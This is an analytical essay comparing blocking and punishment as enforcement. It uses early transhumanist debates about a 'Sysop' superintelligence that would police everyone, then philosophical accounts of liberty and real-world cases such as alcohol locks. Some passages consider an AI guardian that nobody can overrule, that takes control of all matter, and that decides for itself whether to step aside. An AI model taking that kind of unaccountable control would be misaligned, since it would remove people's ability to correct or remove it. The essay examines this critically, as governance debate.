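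Blocking avoids these puzzles, since a system that refuses to erase or copy a mind without its consent doesn't need to find a culprit. It looks most attractive when the harm is instant and irreversible. Yudkowsky also pointed out that if the Sysop divided up the solar system afresh for every new person, people could clone themselves into poverty within seconds. He suggested that the Sysop divide it once, among the people alive at the start, and refuse to create anyone new until the creator handed over enough matter and computing power for that person to live on.

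Bostrom and Shulman's remedy is closer to policing. They imagine an inspector, itself a digital mind, that could search a private computer, report whether it found a crime and then forget everything else. Its source code could be public, so that both sides could check what it did. It would raise *p* without making any act impossible, and deterrence could work reasonably well among minds that had something to lose. They also warn that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide. This would also be a problem for a Sysop, at least one that ran on other people's hardware, because it can't refuse an act it can't recognise.

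The same access could be used to enforce many other rules. Bostrom and Shulman mention minimum wages and laws on gambling, prostitution and drugs, all of which might apply inside computers once most people live there. Yudkowsky's Sysop enforces a short list of rules, but a system able to stop one kind of act can stop others, so only the AI's values would keep the list short. Lessig had the same worry about whoever writes the code.

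### A guardian that changes

Yudkowsky had challenged the list to name one concrete thing that people should be able to do but that a Sysop would not let them do. Jim Fehlinger (2001) replied in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* with a reason to be nervous. To prevent conspiracies, he argued, the Sysop would have to out-think any group of its clients acting together. The clients would want to grow in number and intelligence, so the Sysop would have to keep improving itself for as long as they kept growing, possibly forever. Over that time it might mutate in some unforeseen way. Unlike its clients, it could not take up a different life, because it would always have to protect them.

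Yudkowsky (2001), in his reply under the same heading, objected to the idea that anyone would have programmed the AI to be a protector. In his account, a Sysop is a Friendly superintelligence that has decided people are best served by having one. If the arrangement ever became harmful, it would notice, give up the role and let people go.

That answers the fear of a guardian trapped in its job, but not the fear of one whose judgement has gone wrong, because the Sysop itself would decide whether it still deserved the role. Yudkowsky addressed the second fear more directly in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008). He wanted an AI that never changed itself in a way that might alter its values, with a guarantee strong enough to hold through a billion successive modifications.

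Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought nobody had any idea how to provide such a guarantee. His *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) proposes a more modest guardian, about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals or quickly raising its own intelligence, and a mandate to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would also have to listen to thoughtful people who believed it was misreading its instructions, though Goertzel admits it might misread that instruction too.

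A time limit and a ban on self-improvement would both reduce how far a Sysop could drift. But Fehlinger's Sysop had to keep growing to stay ahead of its clients, and Goertzel's can go without improving itself only because it also prevents anyone else from developing technology that threatens its work. Goertzel accepts that this would temporarily slow everyone's progress.

### The right to leave

Fehlinger also asked whether a person could gain direct control of the matter he ran on, start his own universe and leave the Sysop for good. He asked whether that person could take a friend, or whether all the clients could agree to go together. Corwin had asked more simply why he couldn't run away.

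Yudkowsky told Corwin that he would have to build his starship from SysopMatter, the only matter available. At another star, Corwin's tools would turn whatever he found into more SysopMatter. Probably only unmodified biological bodies could safely do without it. Yudkowsky expected this not to trouble travellers, who would notice the system only if they tried to torture somebody. He told Fehlinger that people could leave without the Sysop if some catastrophe broke the scenario. Torture and child abuse might then return to the universe, but the alternative would be extinction.

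So people may go anywhere, but the system goes with them. Fehlinger's lone traveller harms nobody by leaving, and he may never want to harm anyone. The system accompanies him because he could later create victims out of its reach, and anyone it let out might found a hell polis. The rule against harmful acts thus requires a broader restriction, that nobody may ever be in a position to commit one undetected. It is harder to say whether this takes anything of value from a traveller who would never have harmed anyone, though Yudkowsky thought it did not.

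In *RE: Stem Cell Debate*, another poster, under the name Reason (2001), put the complaint in political terms, arguing that people are not living in a truly free society unless they can dismantle it, and that the Sysop could prevent them only by using force. Atkins replied that the only coercion came from whoever was trying to coerce someone else. He added that people could still get rid of the Sysop by convincing it that its removal was the most Friendly thing to do, which means they could ask for its removal but not force it.

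### Threats that nobody can recognise in advance

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist and computer scientist, objected in August 2001 that the system could not work as described. In *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, Sandberg (2001) says that there are probably undecidable threats, which no finite amount of computing could classify as dangerous or safe. A guardian would then have to either confine people to a small range of technologies that it understood, which most transhumanists would hate, or let some unknown dangers through.

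The idea comes from Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. A perfect detector of harmful programs would contradict this. Someone could take any harmless calculation, add an instruction to release a poison as soon as it finishes, and give the combined program to the detector. That program does harm exactly when the original calculation stops, so the detector could be used to determine whether any calculation stops, which Turing proved impossible. Real computers have limited memory, so the question can be answered in principle, but usually only after an impossibly long search.

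Atkins (2001), in his reply under the same heading, says that the Sysop could simulate anything it came across to see what it did, unless the thing was bigger than the Sysop. Turing's theorem still applies to simulation, because simulating a program for a year shows only that nothing happened in that year. But the Sysop has an easier task than the detector, because it can let the program run and refuse the instruction to release the poison when the program reaches it.

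Sandberg's argument is therefore weaker against a system that blocks acts as they happen than against one that approves inventions beforehand. It still applies to harms that involve no recognisably harmful act, such as deaths from a material that everybody accepted as safe twenty years earlier. Atkins seems to have accepted that some harms would get through, since he told Bone that a Sysop would be worth having even if it prevented only a tenth of the bad things that happen.

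Sandberg preferred a society that keeps changing, in which disasters happen and people develop countermeasures. He thought dispersal and freedom might save some of humanity from a danger that the guardian itself had stumbled on while looking for threats. Atkins regarded this as a gamble. He said that surviving the invention of nuclear weapons so far did not mean humanity would survive giving far greater powers to six billion individuals. He also expected minds to change along with weapons, so that anyone less clever than the cleverest attacker would be unsafe. The two men disagreed about whether a single disaster could be final. Sandberg thought it debatable whether certain technologies would be instantly and thoroughly devastating. If none would be, a society can learn from its disasters, and the case for a Sysop becomes much weaker.

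### The cost of watching everything

Sandberg also argued that enlightened despots make bad rulers because they would need accurate knowledge of everybody's preferences, which no human ruler can have. An AI ruler would have to process about as much information as the whole society does. It would then be a large part of the society, and much of its own activity would need monitoring too. Either growth would have to stop, or society would end up inside an ever more complex system that used most of its resources to monitor itself.

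Atkins replied that the Sysop needed to match only the most complex single being in intelligence, though not in capacity. It would have to examine each new thing once and could then store the "recipe". It might also place copies of itself wherever people settled. He expected the cost to stay fairly stable, like that of electricity or government.

A little algebra shows where they part. Let the inhabitants use *N* units of computing, and suppose that checking one unit takes *c* units. The Sysop's own activity, *M*, needs checking as well, so

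*M* = *c*(*N* + *M*), which gives *M* = *cN* / (1 − *c*).

If *c* is a tenth, the Sysop needs about a ninth as much computing as everyone else together. If *c* is a half, it needs as much as they do, and if *c* is nine-tenths, it needs nine times as much. The total stays finite as long as *c* is below one, even though the checking must itself be checked. Sandberg's prediction that society will spend most of its resources on monitoring comes true once *c* passes a half.

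Neither of them estimated *c*. Stored recipes would lower it for things that many people use, but not for minds that constantly rewrite themselves, since each revision would be new. The Sysop has an easier job than Sandberg's despot in one respect, because it only needs to know whether the people affected by an act have agreed to it, not what everybody wants. But its job may be harder than Atkins allowed if Fehlinger was right that it must out-think any alliance, not just match the cleverest individual.

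### From guardian to background rules

During this argument, Atkins told Sandberg that the institute had removed nearly all references to the Sysop from its website months earlier. It now used the term "Transition Guide" for an AI that would guide humanity through the arrival of superintelligence and might or might not become a Sysop afterwards.

Yudkowsky's next large proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), gives an AI the initial task of working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. He hoped the resulting world would have a small set of universal background rules that behaved like laws of nature rather than legal regulations. People could learn them all in a reasonable time and use them to plan their lives. He left these rules out of the AI's initial design because they were his own guesses and because a rule is harder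 to remove once it is part of the structure. To keep people from being stuck with the arrangement, the system would replace itself or shut down if their considered wishes turned against it.

By 2008 he had come to imagine the guardian as temporary, a superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background and finally vanish when nobody needed it any more. The economist Robin Hanson, whom he was answering, still objected that many people would see an attempt to build an AI that took over the world as an act of war against them, however fair its makers believed it to be.

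In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky explained why he wanted fixed rules. He had thought it backward of judges to follow precedent until he learned that precedent makes the law predictable, so people can plan around it. He then imagined an AI that wants him to have at least a million dollars. It foresees that he will earn $999,750 and gives him the missing $250. The gift is tiny, but the AI would have given him the whole million if he had stayed in bed, so his work made no difference to how much he ended up with. An AI that gave him a million dollars and left would help him far more and interfere less, because every dollar he earned would add to the million.

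He concluded that the least harmful help might be a world with improved rules and no "meddling gods". People don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes, because they know it has no exceptions, so they learn to use it.

A Sysop could fit this description if it refused the same acts every time and otherwise did nothing. It would then be more like gravity than like the AI that tops up people's earnings. A reader doubted that the improved rules could be so simple, and thought that applying them might take something with a mind. Someone replied that judges reason in complicated ways, yet people predict them fairly well because people reason in similar ways, but conceded that a guardian more intelligent than humans would be harder to predict. A rule about consent seems to need something more like a judge than a law of physics, because what counts as agreement depends on what both people understood.

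## What a threat and a barrier each do to freedom

Atkins and the poster called Reason argued over the Sysop, and partly over what freedom is. Philosophers have at least three accounts of freedom, which differ on how threats and barriers affect it.

### When nobody stops you

On the pure negative account, a person is free to do something as long as no other person makes it physically impossible. A speed limiter makes a driver unfree to do 80, but a speeding fine does not, because he can still do 80 and pay the fine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) traces this idea to Thomas Hobbes. The account's main modern defenders are Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer.

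An obstacle makes someone unfree only if it comes from other people. Someone trapped at home by a snowdrift is unable to leave, but he is unfree to leave only if somebody has locked him in. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI guardian's rules might come to feel like gravity. Gravity makes nobody unfree in this sense, but the guardian's rules would, however natural they felt, because people built the guardian.

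On this account, freedom also doesn't depend on what people want. If it did, a person could become freer by wanting less, and a contented slave would count as free. A speed limiter therefore reduces the freedom of drivers who would never speed, and SysopMatter reduces the freedom of a traveller who would never hurt anyone, though these losses may not matter much.

A mugger who says "your money or your life" makes it dangerous to refuse, but not impossible. Steiner, in *Individual Liberty*, accepts that a threat therefore takes away no liberty. The victim becomes unfree only if he refuses and the mugger shoots him. By the same reasoning, a law against theft takes no liberty from the people who obey it, which is hard to believe.

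Carter, Kramer and others reply that Steiner overlooks combinations of acts. Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, illustrates the idea with a park and a beach that lie far away in opposite directions. A person may be free to visit either one today but not both. Similarly, the mugger's victim can keep his wallet or avoid being stabbed, but not both. A law against theft takes away the combination of stealing and then staying at liberty, whereas a barrier takes away the theft itself and so every combination that includes it.

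### Counting what is left

Steiner proposed measuring a person's freedom as a ratio:

freedom = *F* / (*F* + *U*),

where *F* is the number of acts the person is free to perform and *U* is the number that he is unfree to perform. The unfree acts have to appear in the sum because a person can gain new freedoms and new restrictions at the same time.

To use the ratio, we have to decide what counts as a single act. Suppose a man tenses his finger, pulls a trigger, kills a hostage-taker and saves four lives. Carter counts this as one act, because the man did nothing beyond tensing his finger and could have foreseen the rest. Carter also counts kinds of act, so buying a novel and buying a textbook are both cases of buying a book.

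Lucy adapts an example of Carter's in which a person might walk down a street, take and drink a neighbour's orange juice, and walk on. One passer-by can do all three, a ratio of 1. Another can do only two, a ratio of 2/3, because a geofence (an electronic boundary) keeps him away from the juice. Lucy concludes that the first has more freedom and one more opportunity to exercise agency.

We can compare a barrier with punishment by counting combinations of acts. Suppose the passer-by can choose whether to do each of the three acts independently of the others. He then has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 courses of action, from doing none of the acts to doing all three. Four of them include taking the juice, so a barrier around it leaves him the other four.

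If there is no barrier but the police always detain a thief before he can walk on, he can still take the juice. He loses the two courses of action in which he takes it and then walks on, which leaves six. If the police catch only one thief in ten, he loses each of those two courses with a probability of 0.1, so his expected number of courses is 6 + (2 × 0.9) = 7.8.

| Arrangement | Courses of action left | Share of the original 8 |
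|---|---|---|
| No rule | 8 | 100% |
| Barrier around the juice | 4 | 50% |
| Certain detention after the theft | 6 | 75% |
| Detention with probability 0.1 | 7.8 (expected) | 97.5% |

The order stays the same when the acts aren't independent. If he has to walk down the street before he can do anything else, he starts with five courses. The barrier leaves him three, certain detention leaves four, and a one-in-ten chance of detention leaves 4.9.

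The length of the punishment matters more. Suppose he might do ten different things after taking the juice, and detention rules out all ten. He starts with 4,096 courses of action. The barrier leaves 2,048 and certain detention leaves 2,050, so a long and certain punishment removes almost as many as a barrier. With a one-in-ten chance of detention, he expects to keep about 3,891, or 95%. Threats remove little freedom on this measure mainly because the police miss most offenders.

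Becker's cheapest policy, which is to punish rarely but very severely, therefore also does well on this measure, although the average doesn't show how badly the policy treats the few people caught.

### Adding the neighbour

So far only the passer-by's freedom has entered the sum. But the neighbour can't drink juice that somebody has taken. Suppose that she also has three acts to do or leave undone, one of which is drinking the juice. A theft costs her four of her eight courses. Let *q* be the probability that the passer-by steals despite a one-in-ten chance of detention. The two people's totals are then

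barrier: 4 + 8 = 12

threat: 7.8 + (8 − 4*q*) = 15.8 − 4*q*.

If the harm is a lost drink, the barrier gives the higher total only if the passer-by is almost certain to steal (*q* above 95%).

The result changes if the harm is greater. Suppose he would poison the juice instead of drinking it. If the neighbour dies, she can do none of her three acts, so she loses seven of her eight courses. The barrier then gives the higher total once *q* passes about 54%. If he would poison a reservoir that supplies a hundred people like her, the barrier gives the higher total once *q* passes about half of one per cent.

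In general, the barrier comes out ahead when

*q* × (number of victims) × (courses each victim loses) > 3.8,

where 3.8 is what the passer-by gives up by facing a barrier instead of a threat. If many people walk past, each of them gives up 3.8, and *q* becomes the average probability for all of them. That average is tiny for ordinary pedestrians and ordinary thefts. Threats therefore do better against petty crime, while barriers do better against acts by which one person can harm thousands. Yudkowsky's fear of hell polises was a fear of the second kind of act.

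The sum leaves out the stops, searches and cameras that policing requires. A full comparison of how widely the two methods interfere with freedom would have to include them.

### Whether the counting makes sense

Some philosophers reject such sums altogether. Ronald Dworkin found it bizarre to treat liberty as a commodity that comes in amounts. Charles Taylor called a quantitative conception of freedom "a non-starter". He imagined someone defending communist Albania as freer than Britain because, although it had abolished religion, it probably had far fewer traffic lights per head. If all acts count equally, London's traffic lights might restrict freedom more than a ban on worship does.

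Steiner asked whether a poor farmer in the Appalachians really has more liberty than an inmate of a comfortable modern prison. Critics, as Carter explains, argue either that nobody can measure pure negative freedom or that the measurements contradict our ordinary comparisons. Carter answers that part of the value of freedom is simply having it, apart from the particular things it lets a person do. In practice, he would estimate freedom from substitutes such as indexes of civil liberties. Lucy points out the irony that counting acts would be easiest in a society that monitored everyone's movements.

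John Locke distinguished liberty from licence, and said that a hedge which only keeps us out of bogs and off precipices hardly deserves to be called confinement. On this view, far fewer barriers would count as restricting freedom. If stealing is no part of liberty, a barrier around the juice takes no freedom from the passer-by. But then nobody can say whether a barrier restricts freedom without first deciding whether the rule behind it is a good one. Anyone who accepted the American laws that treated a runaway slave as stolen property could say that a barrier to the slave's escape did not restrict the slave's freedom.

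The measure probably works best for comparing ways of enforcing a single rule, because they all concern the same act. It is much weaker as a measure of how free a whole society is. Even for a single rule, the result depends on how many later acts one includes.

### Acting under someone's threat

Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) gives threats a larger role. On its account, roughly, one person coerces another into not doing something if he threatens a consequence to prevent the act, the threat makes the act substantially less attractive, and the other person holds back partly to avoid the consequence. Çakır notes that for Nozick no act counts as coerced without a threat.

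On this account, the law coerces someone who would steal the juice if they weren't afraid of prison. It doesn't coerce someone who never thought of stealing, or a thief who goes ahead anyway. The geofence coerces nobody, because nobody holds back out of fear. But Nozick thinks a barrier can make people unfree without coercing them. If I lure you into an escape-proof room in New York, he says, I have not coerced you into staying away from Chicago, but I have made you unfree to go there.

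Garnett argues that freedom requires the absence of both prevention and coercion, and that neither is a form of the other. Prevention limits what a person is free to do, while coercion affects whether he does it freely. For example, a man who gives a mugger his wallet is free to hand it over but does not do so freely.

He supports this with a thought experiment in which A puts a chip in B's heart that lets A kill him at any moment by pressing a button. A uses this power to make B serve him. After five years the chip fails without either of them knowing, and B goes on obeying for another five. During those later years, nothing prevents B from walking away unharmed. If only prevention counted, B would have become free when the chip failed, yet he is as much under A's control as before.

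A dummy speed camera has a similar effect. It takes no combination of acts away from drivers, since nobody will fine them, but they slow down because they fear a fine. A barrier can also work only because someone believes it is there. Kramer imagines a kidnapper who puts a woman called Kathy in a shed and forgets to lock it. She assumes that the door is locked and never tries it. Kramer says that she is free to leave but doesn't use that freedom. Garnett agrees that nothing prevents her from leaving, but he thinks B's case shows that there is more to say about a person's freedom.

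Some criminal laws may not coerce people the way a mugger does. The mugger demands a particular act, while a law against theft forbids one act and leaves the rest open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, David Miller would reserve "coercion" for making someone do a particular thing and use "prevention" for merely inhibiting an act. This would put the law against theft closer to the geofence.

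*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* describes another division. Some theorists judge whether a proposal is coercive by whether it leaves its target worse off than he was before. Others look at the person making it, including how much damage he can do and how likely he is to do it. The first test distinguishes prison, which leaves the thief worse off, from an order to return the juice, which only puts him back where he started. The second draws attention to the state's power, which the state needs for barriers as well as threats.

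### Living under someone's power

The republican account of freedom, whose foremost proponent is the philosopher Philip Pettit, is about the power to interfere. A slave with a kind master may go through life without interference, but according to Pettit she is still unfree, because her master could interfere whenever he liked and answer to nobody. Pettit calls this domination. Interference is not domination if institutions force those who interfere to follow the interests that people themselves avow.

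On this account, neither method is better for freedom in itself. A speeding fine is compatible with freedom if a published statute sets it and drivers can appeal, and so is a speed limiter that a statute fixes at 70 mph. A police officer who can stop anyone without having to explain why dominates drivers. So does a manufacturer that can change the top speed of every car it has sold, overnight and without asking, even if it never does. The barrier extends this power to more people, because one engineer can change every car at once.

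A Sysop would be the kind master on the largest scale. Atkins said that people could get rid of it by persuading it to go, but a slave can also try persuasion. For Pettit, people must have some means of holding the AI to their interests, even if it happens to share them.

Defenders of the negative account reply that they can explain what is wrong with the master's power without a new idea of freedom. They say that such power makes interference more likely, and that people who must grovel to get what they want have lost the option of getting it without groveling. If they are right, a guardian that was certain never to abuse its position would take away only the freedom to do the acts it blocked.

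Republican theorists hold that freedom requires other people's interference to be impossible, not just improbable. Taken literally, this asks too much, since a stranger could always stab me in the street. Pettit and others therefore require only that nobody can interfere with impunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a stabbing is still possible with impunity if 70% of stabbings lead to prosecution, and notes that some people would be stabbed even if every attacker were prosecuted.

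A barrier could satisfy the original requirement, which a sanction can't. If a Sysop made stabbing impossible, all pedestrians would be at its mercy instead of one another's. Republicans can accept this only if someone can check the Sysop, and in Yudkowsky's scenario nobody can overrule it.

Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett (2019) tried to soften the requirement by arguing that we can ignore somebody's possible ill will if learning that he has none would make no practical difference to how people behave. In a society where husbands may control their wives, learning that one husband is kind makes employers more willing to hire his wife. In a city where everyone already expects husbands not to interfere, the same news changes nothing. Critics say that this only amounts to saying that interference is unlikely. A new Sysop would fail the test anyway, since most people would make very different plans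 if they learned that it was benevolent, though it might pass after a thousand peaceful years.

### Hart's choosing system

In *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gives a reason for valuing punishment that has little to do with how many acts it leaves open. He starts from the fact that criminal courts usually excuse people who acted by accident or mistake, under gross threats, or while insane. Bentham explained these excuses by saying that the threat of punishment cannot influence such people, so punishing them causes suffering for no benefit.

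Hart replies that this doesn't follow. Punishing someone who really had an accident could still deter others, because some offenders now commit crimes hoping to fake an excuse. Abolishing excuses might therefore make the law more effective, but Hart thinks we would still want to keep them because they protect the individual from society's demands.

Hart explains what excuses protect by comparing criminal law with the law of wills and contracts. Courts refuse to enforce a will that somebody signed by mistake or under duress, because the purpose of a will is to give effect to a person's choice. Criminal law with excuses also gives weight to people's choices. Hart calls it a "choosing system", in which people can find out roughly what punishment an act would bring. It gives them reasons to obey but leaves the decision to them. He contrasts this with hypnosis, propaganda and conditioning. He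 also denies that a punishment is merely a price.

He then imagines a criminal law without excuses. People could no longer predict when they would be punished, since bumping into someone by accident could put them in jail. What happened to them would depend less on their choices. They would also be punished without having had the satisfaction of doing what they wanted.

Blocking lets people predict the consequences of their actions, often better than punishment does. A driver with a limiter fixed at 70 knows exactly what will happen when he presses the pedal, while a driver who risks a fine has to guess where the police are. Real fines also fall short of Hart's ideal. He notes that many minor offences, such as selling adulterated milk, allow no excuse even for someone who took proper care. Speeding is commonly one of them, so a driver with a faulty speedometer has to pay. A limiter would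 have prevented both the offence and the fine.

This advantage disappears if people don't know the rule or can't tell how the system will apply it. Software that changes without notice is no easier to plan around than an erratic judge, and the same may be true of a Sysop that has to judge consent.

Hart's worry that people will be penalized without getting any satisfaction hardly applies to blocking, because a blocked person can't take the juice but isn't sent to jail either. Most of Hart's argument is about whom a state may fairly punish, so it doesn't count against a method that punishes nobody.

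Blocking an act takes away the decision whether to obey. Under a choosing system, a driver taking an injured friend to hospital can decide that speeding is worth a fine. With a limiter set at 70 miles an hour, he can decide only how to drive within that limit. Hart admits that few people ever ask themselves whether to obey or pay, and that most obey without thinking, but he still values being able to ask.

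The possibility of disobeying matters most under bad laws. Hart mentions South Africa under apartheid, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, where one might be thankful that a repressive law at least punished only people who had knowingly broken it. People could still choose to defy such a law, and they had some chance of escaping punishment. If an effective barrier enforced the same law, fewer people would go to prison, but nobody could disobey.

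## Whether blocking interferes more narrowly or more widely than punishment

People often disagree over whether blocking or punishment intrudes more on everyday life, even when they are discussing the same system. Atkins held that everyone in the Sysop scenario would be completely free, except to interfere with others against their will. He preferred this to American law, with its many one-size-fits-all rules. Worley (2001), in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, considered the same arrangement a safe cage.

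Atkins and Worley could both be right. Atkins was considering the acts that people would lose, while Worley objected to something else controlling all his acts, including the ones it allowed.

### Five ways to count

An enforcement method can be narrow in at least five respects, and neither method is narrower in all of them.

| What one counts | Blocking | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts stopped | Nearly all | Those that the threat makes not worth doing |
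| Lawful acts lost | Those that the device mistakes for forbidden ones | Those that people avoid out of fear |
| People affected | Everyone who uses the device | Everyone hears the threat, but police and courts deal with relatively few |
| Observation | Every attempt, unless the barrier treats all comers alike | Mostly suspects, plus whatever patrols and cameras see |
| Harm to each offender | He can't do the act | Fine, criminal record or prison |

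Blocking stops more forbidden acts, which is its purpose, but it also makes an imperfect rule stricter. Rich imagines a city that sets a speed limit because most accidents on a road involve cars exceeding it. Some drivers could safely go faster. A fine needlessly deters a few of them, but a limiter would stop them all. Rich suspects that citizens accept some criminal laws only because they don't expect full enforcement. Some places have outlawed speed traps or red-light cameras, which critics call unfair because they catch too many people. A legislature that noticed this problem could raise the speed limit when it introduced limiters.

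A block interferes with lawful acts when it *overblocks*, meaning it stops acts that the rule-makers did not mean to forbid. A limiter can enforce a speed limit exactly because the rule depends only on the vehicle's speed. But Rich points out that most crimes depend on what the offender intended, or on circumstances that no device measures well. A block designed to prevent such crimes therefore has to stop some lawful acts, let some crimes through, or both.

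Blocking can reach far more sites than intended. In 2002 Pennsylvania passed a law that let the state make internet providers block sites carrying child pornography. The providers mostly blocked by numerical address, which many unrelated sites can share. A federal court struck the law down in 2004, after finding that the providers had blocked more than a million innocent sites to block fewer than 400 targeted ones.

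Punishment deters some lawful acts because people fear a penalty. This effect, called *chilling*, is harder to see than the blocking of lawful acts. After prosecutors charge a colleague with prescribing too much of a strong painkiller, a doctor may prescribe too little, and nobody records which patients go home in pain.

Blocking generally affects more people than punishment does. If every new car had an alcohol lock, the locks would eventually reach everyone who drives, whereas American police made about 1.4 million arrests for drunk driving in 2010. But police also stop people they don't arrest. Rich cites expert testimony that officers at sobriety checkpoints arrest about one driver in a hundred, and the others still lose some time and privacy. Critics also say that police can single out poor neighbourhoods when they choose where to put checkpoints, while alcohol locks treat all drivers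 alike.

How much a block intrudes also depends on what it requires people to do. Existing alcohol locks make the driver blow into a tube before the car will start. Rich holds that forcing people to do something generally intrudes on them more than preventing them from doing something, so a sensor that automatically reads a driver's breath or skin intrudes less than these locks.

The amount of observation depends on the kind of barrier. Window bars gather no information, because they keep everybody out. A barrier that lets some acts through has to check every act, including many that come close to breaking the rule. An alcohol lock would reveal who regularly drives after a legal drink at lunch, and Rich expects insurers and advertisers to want that information. He also expects pressure to add other instruments, such as a satellite tracker, once the device is in the car. A lock that kept no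 records would protect privacy best, but a driver it wrongly stopped would struggle to prove the mistake.

Punishment lets the state investigate after a harmful act and look mainly at suspects. The state loses this advantage if it puts cameras everywhere to raise the chance of conviction. Becker's cheapest policy, rare and very severe punishment, needs the least watching but does the most harm to each person caught. So a state that relies on threats can watch people less or punish offenders mildly, but it can't easily do both.

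### Yudkowsky's Standing Challenge

Yudkowsky defended the Sysop mainly by arguing that it would not stop people from doing anything lawful. In March 2001 Worley complained that the Sysop would stop him from using his own computing hardware as he wished, even though his own nanobots (microscopic robots) would have built it. The same day Yudkowsky posted what he called his Standing Challenge to the mailing list: "Name one concrete thing that you should be able to do" but that a Sysop would not allow. Having full control of one's nanobots did not count, because he considered that an intangible quality. Critics had to say what they wanted to do with the nanobots.

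The challenge is hard to meet because complaints about a powerful guardian tend to be general, and a person who can't name any lost act seems to have lost only the ability to hurt people. The Sysop would also permit things that cautious governments might not. According to another post in these debates, it would let a person try to rewire his own neurons unaided, though the writer advised against it. Criminal codes, by contrast, include offences such as drug use, in which the main victim may be the person who commits them.

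Robert Bradbury, another member of the list, took up the challenge within hours. He proposed to manufacture a conscious girlfriend with a timer that would take her apart after 24 hours and a built-in memory of having agreed to it. Yudkowsky thought this was probably child abuse. But he said Bradbury would do nothing wrong by borrowing a copy of a woman who had concluded, without pressure or false beliefs, that she wouldn't mind someone copying her, altering the copy, using it and erasing it.

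Bradbury's example fails as an answer, since few people would say he should be able to do this, but it shows how much a Sysop would have to decide. The two companions might behave identically and remember agreeing in the same words, so only their histories would distinguish them. The Sysop would also have to judge whether the woman's consent covers an altered copy, who might object if asked.

A few days later, the list came closer to an answer. List member Samantha Atkins asked whether someone who creates minds on his own hardware must keep supplying them with computing power forever, and whether requiring this would coerce him. Bradbury agreed that if created minds had too many rights, the children could enslave the parents. Yudkowsky seemed to be moving towards a world in which nobody could create a conscious being that lacked full rights, which Bradbury likened to birth control built into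 matter.

Having a child one can't afford is a concrete act, and most people think the law should not forbid it. Today, the state may make the parents support the child, or may provide the support itself. Yudkowsky's Sysop would prevent the birth, because it would require parents to provide for the child in advance. He proposed the rule to guard against mass cloning, a danger that hardly applies to a couple who want one child and have used up their share of the solar system. If this case counts, the challenge has at least one answer.

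Fehlinger's suggestion that all the clients might agree to leave the Sysop behind is harder to classify. Yudkowsky quoted it in his reply but answered only the worry about a guardian that goes wrong. He would have allowed flying to another star, since that is a concrete act. Flying there unsupervised is the same act under different conditions, so he could have dismissed the lack of supervision as another intangible quality. The terms of the challenge thus exclude what bothered Worley, and what Pettit calls domination, because a person under someone else's power may still be able to do every concrete thing he cares about.

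A poster called Emlyn said that nobody on the list could answer, because nobody had any idea what the Sysop would forbid. Yudkowsky replied that the real question was how far one expected it to decide correctly. His reply concedes a good deal, because a Sysop that never misjudges what people should be able to do will by definition never block any of it. The challenge therefore tests the Sysop's judgement and has little to do with the difference between blocking and punishing. A court that never made mistakes and punished the same few wrongs would do almost as well, as long as people trusted it enough not to avoid lawful acts.

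The challenge also leaves out how many people a method affects and how much monitoring it involves. A Sysop would constantly check what everyone did. Yudkowsky's assurance that peaceful people would never notice it addresses inconvenience but not privacy.

### What happens to the person who is stopped

Blocking interferes less than punishment when measured by the harm to each offender. A driver stopped by an alcohol lock has to call a taxi, and a would-be murderer in the Sysop scenario gets an error message and goes home. According to Rich, an American driver arrested for drunk driving can pay more than $10,000 in legal fees and other expenses, even for a first offence. Repeat offenders may go to prison, where they lose their jobs and put their families under strain. Imprisoning each of them cost the public a little under $24,000 a year at the time of his sources.

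Blocking would not abolish prisons, since some people would still get past the device. It is less clear what to do with people who try and fail. Criminal law normally punishes attempts, partly because an attempt shows a wish to commit the crime. Rich argues that this evidence is weaker when people know about the block. Suppose a woman has had two glasses of wine. She wouldn't risk driving an ordinary car, but in a car with a lock she can press the starter and rely on the lock to keep the car from starting if she is over the limit. An observer can't tell her from someone who is willing to drive drunk.

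This gives the state a reason not to punish failed attempts, which would make blocking even milder. But it would also let people keep trying. If a block fails once in a hundred attempts and each attempt is independent, somebody who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A state that wants to prevent murder by blocking it therefore can't treat failed attempts as harmless. It might reasonably do so for alcohol locks, because a driver who keeps trying will eventually be sober.

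The mildness of blocking also has to be weighed against the number of people it affects. If an alcohol lock delayed each of 200 million drivers by two seconds a day, they would together lose about 4,600 years every year. It is disputable whether such a total means anything, since nobody suffers noticeably from a two-second delay, whereas a person who spends a year in prison does. People who refuse to add up tiny burdens will think blocking interferes much more narrowly than those who add them up.

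### Mill's warning

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill accepted that governments should take precautions against crime as well as punish it, but he thought that their preventive function was "far more liable to be abused, to the prejudice of liberty" than their punitive one. His reason was that officials can fairly describe almost any legitimate freedom as making some crime easier. Owning a ladder or a van makes burglary easier, for example, as does going out after dark. An official who wants to prevent burglary could justify restricting any of these, whereas a prosecutor has to show that somebody did something wrong.

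Mill's example was the sale of poisons. If people bought poison only to commit murder, the state could rightly ban it, but a ban would also affect people who buy it for useful purposes. He also rejected requiring a doctor's certificate from every buyer, because it would make poison more expensive for everyone and sometimes impossible to get.

Mill preferred a register in which the seller would record the buyer's name and address, the time of the sale, the type and quantity of poison and the purpose the buyer gave. A buyer without a prescription might have to bring a witness. Honest people could get what they needed with little trouble, while a poisoner would find it much harder to escape detection. In Becker's terms, the register raises the probability of conviction, *p*. He accepted more observation of lawful buyers so that none of them would have to go without, which is roughly the opposite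 of what window bars do.

A modern state could easily make the choice that Mill rejected. Rich mentions databases of shoppers' purchases, which the state could adapt to stop people buying the ingredients of methamphetamine or explosives. Some of those ingredients are also in cold remedies and fertiliser, so the state would have to block ordinary customers too or guess at buyers' motives.

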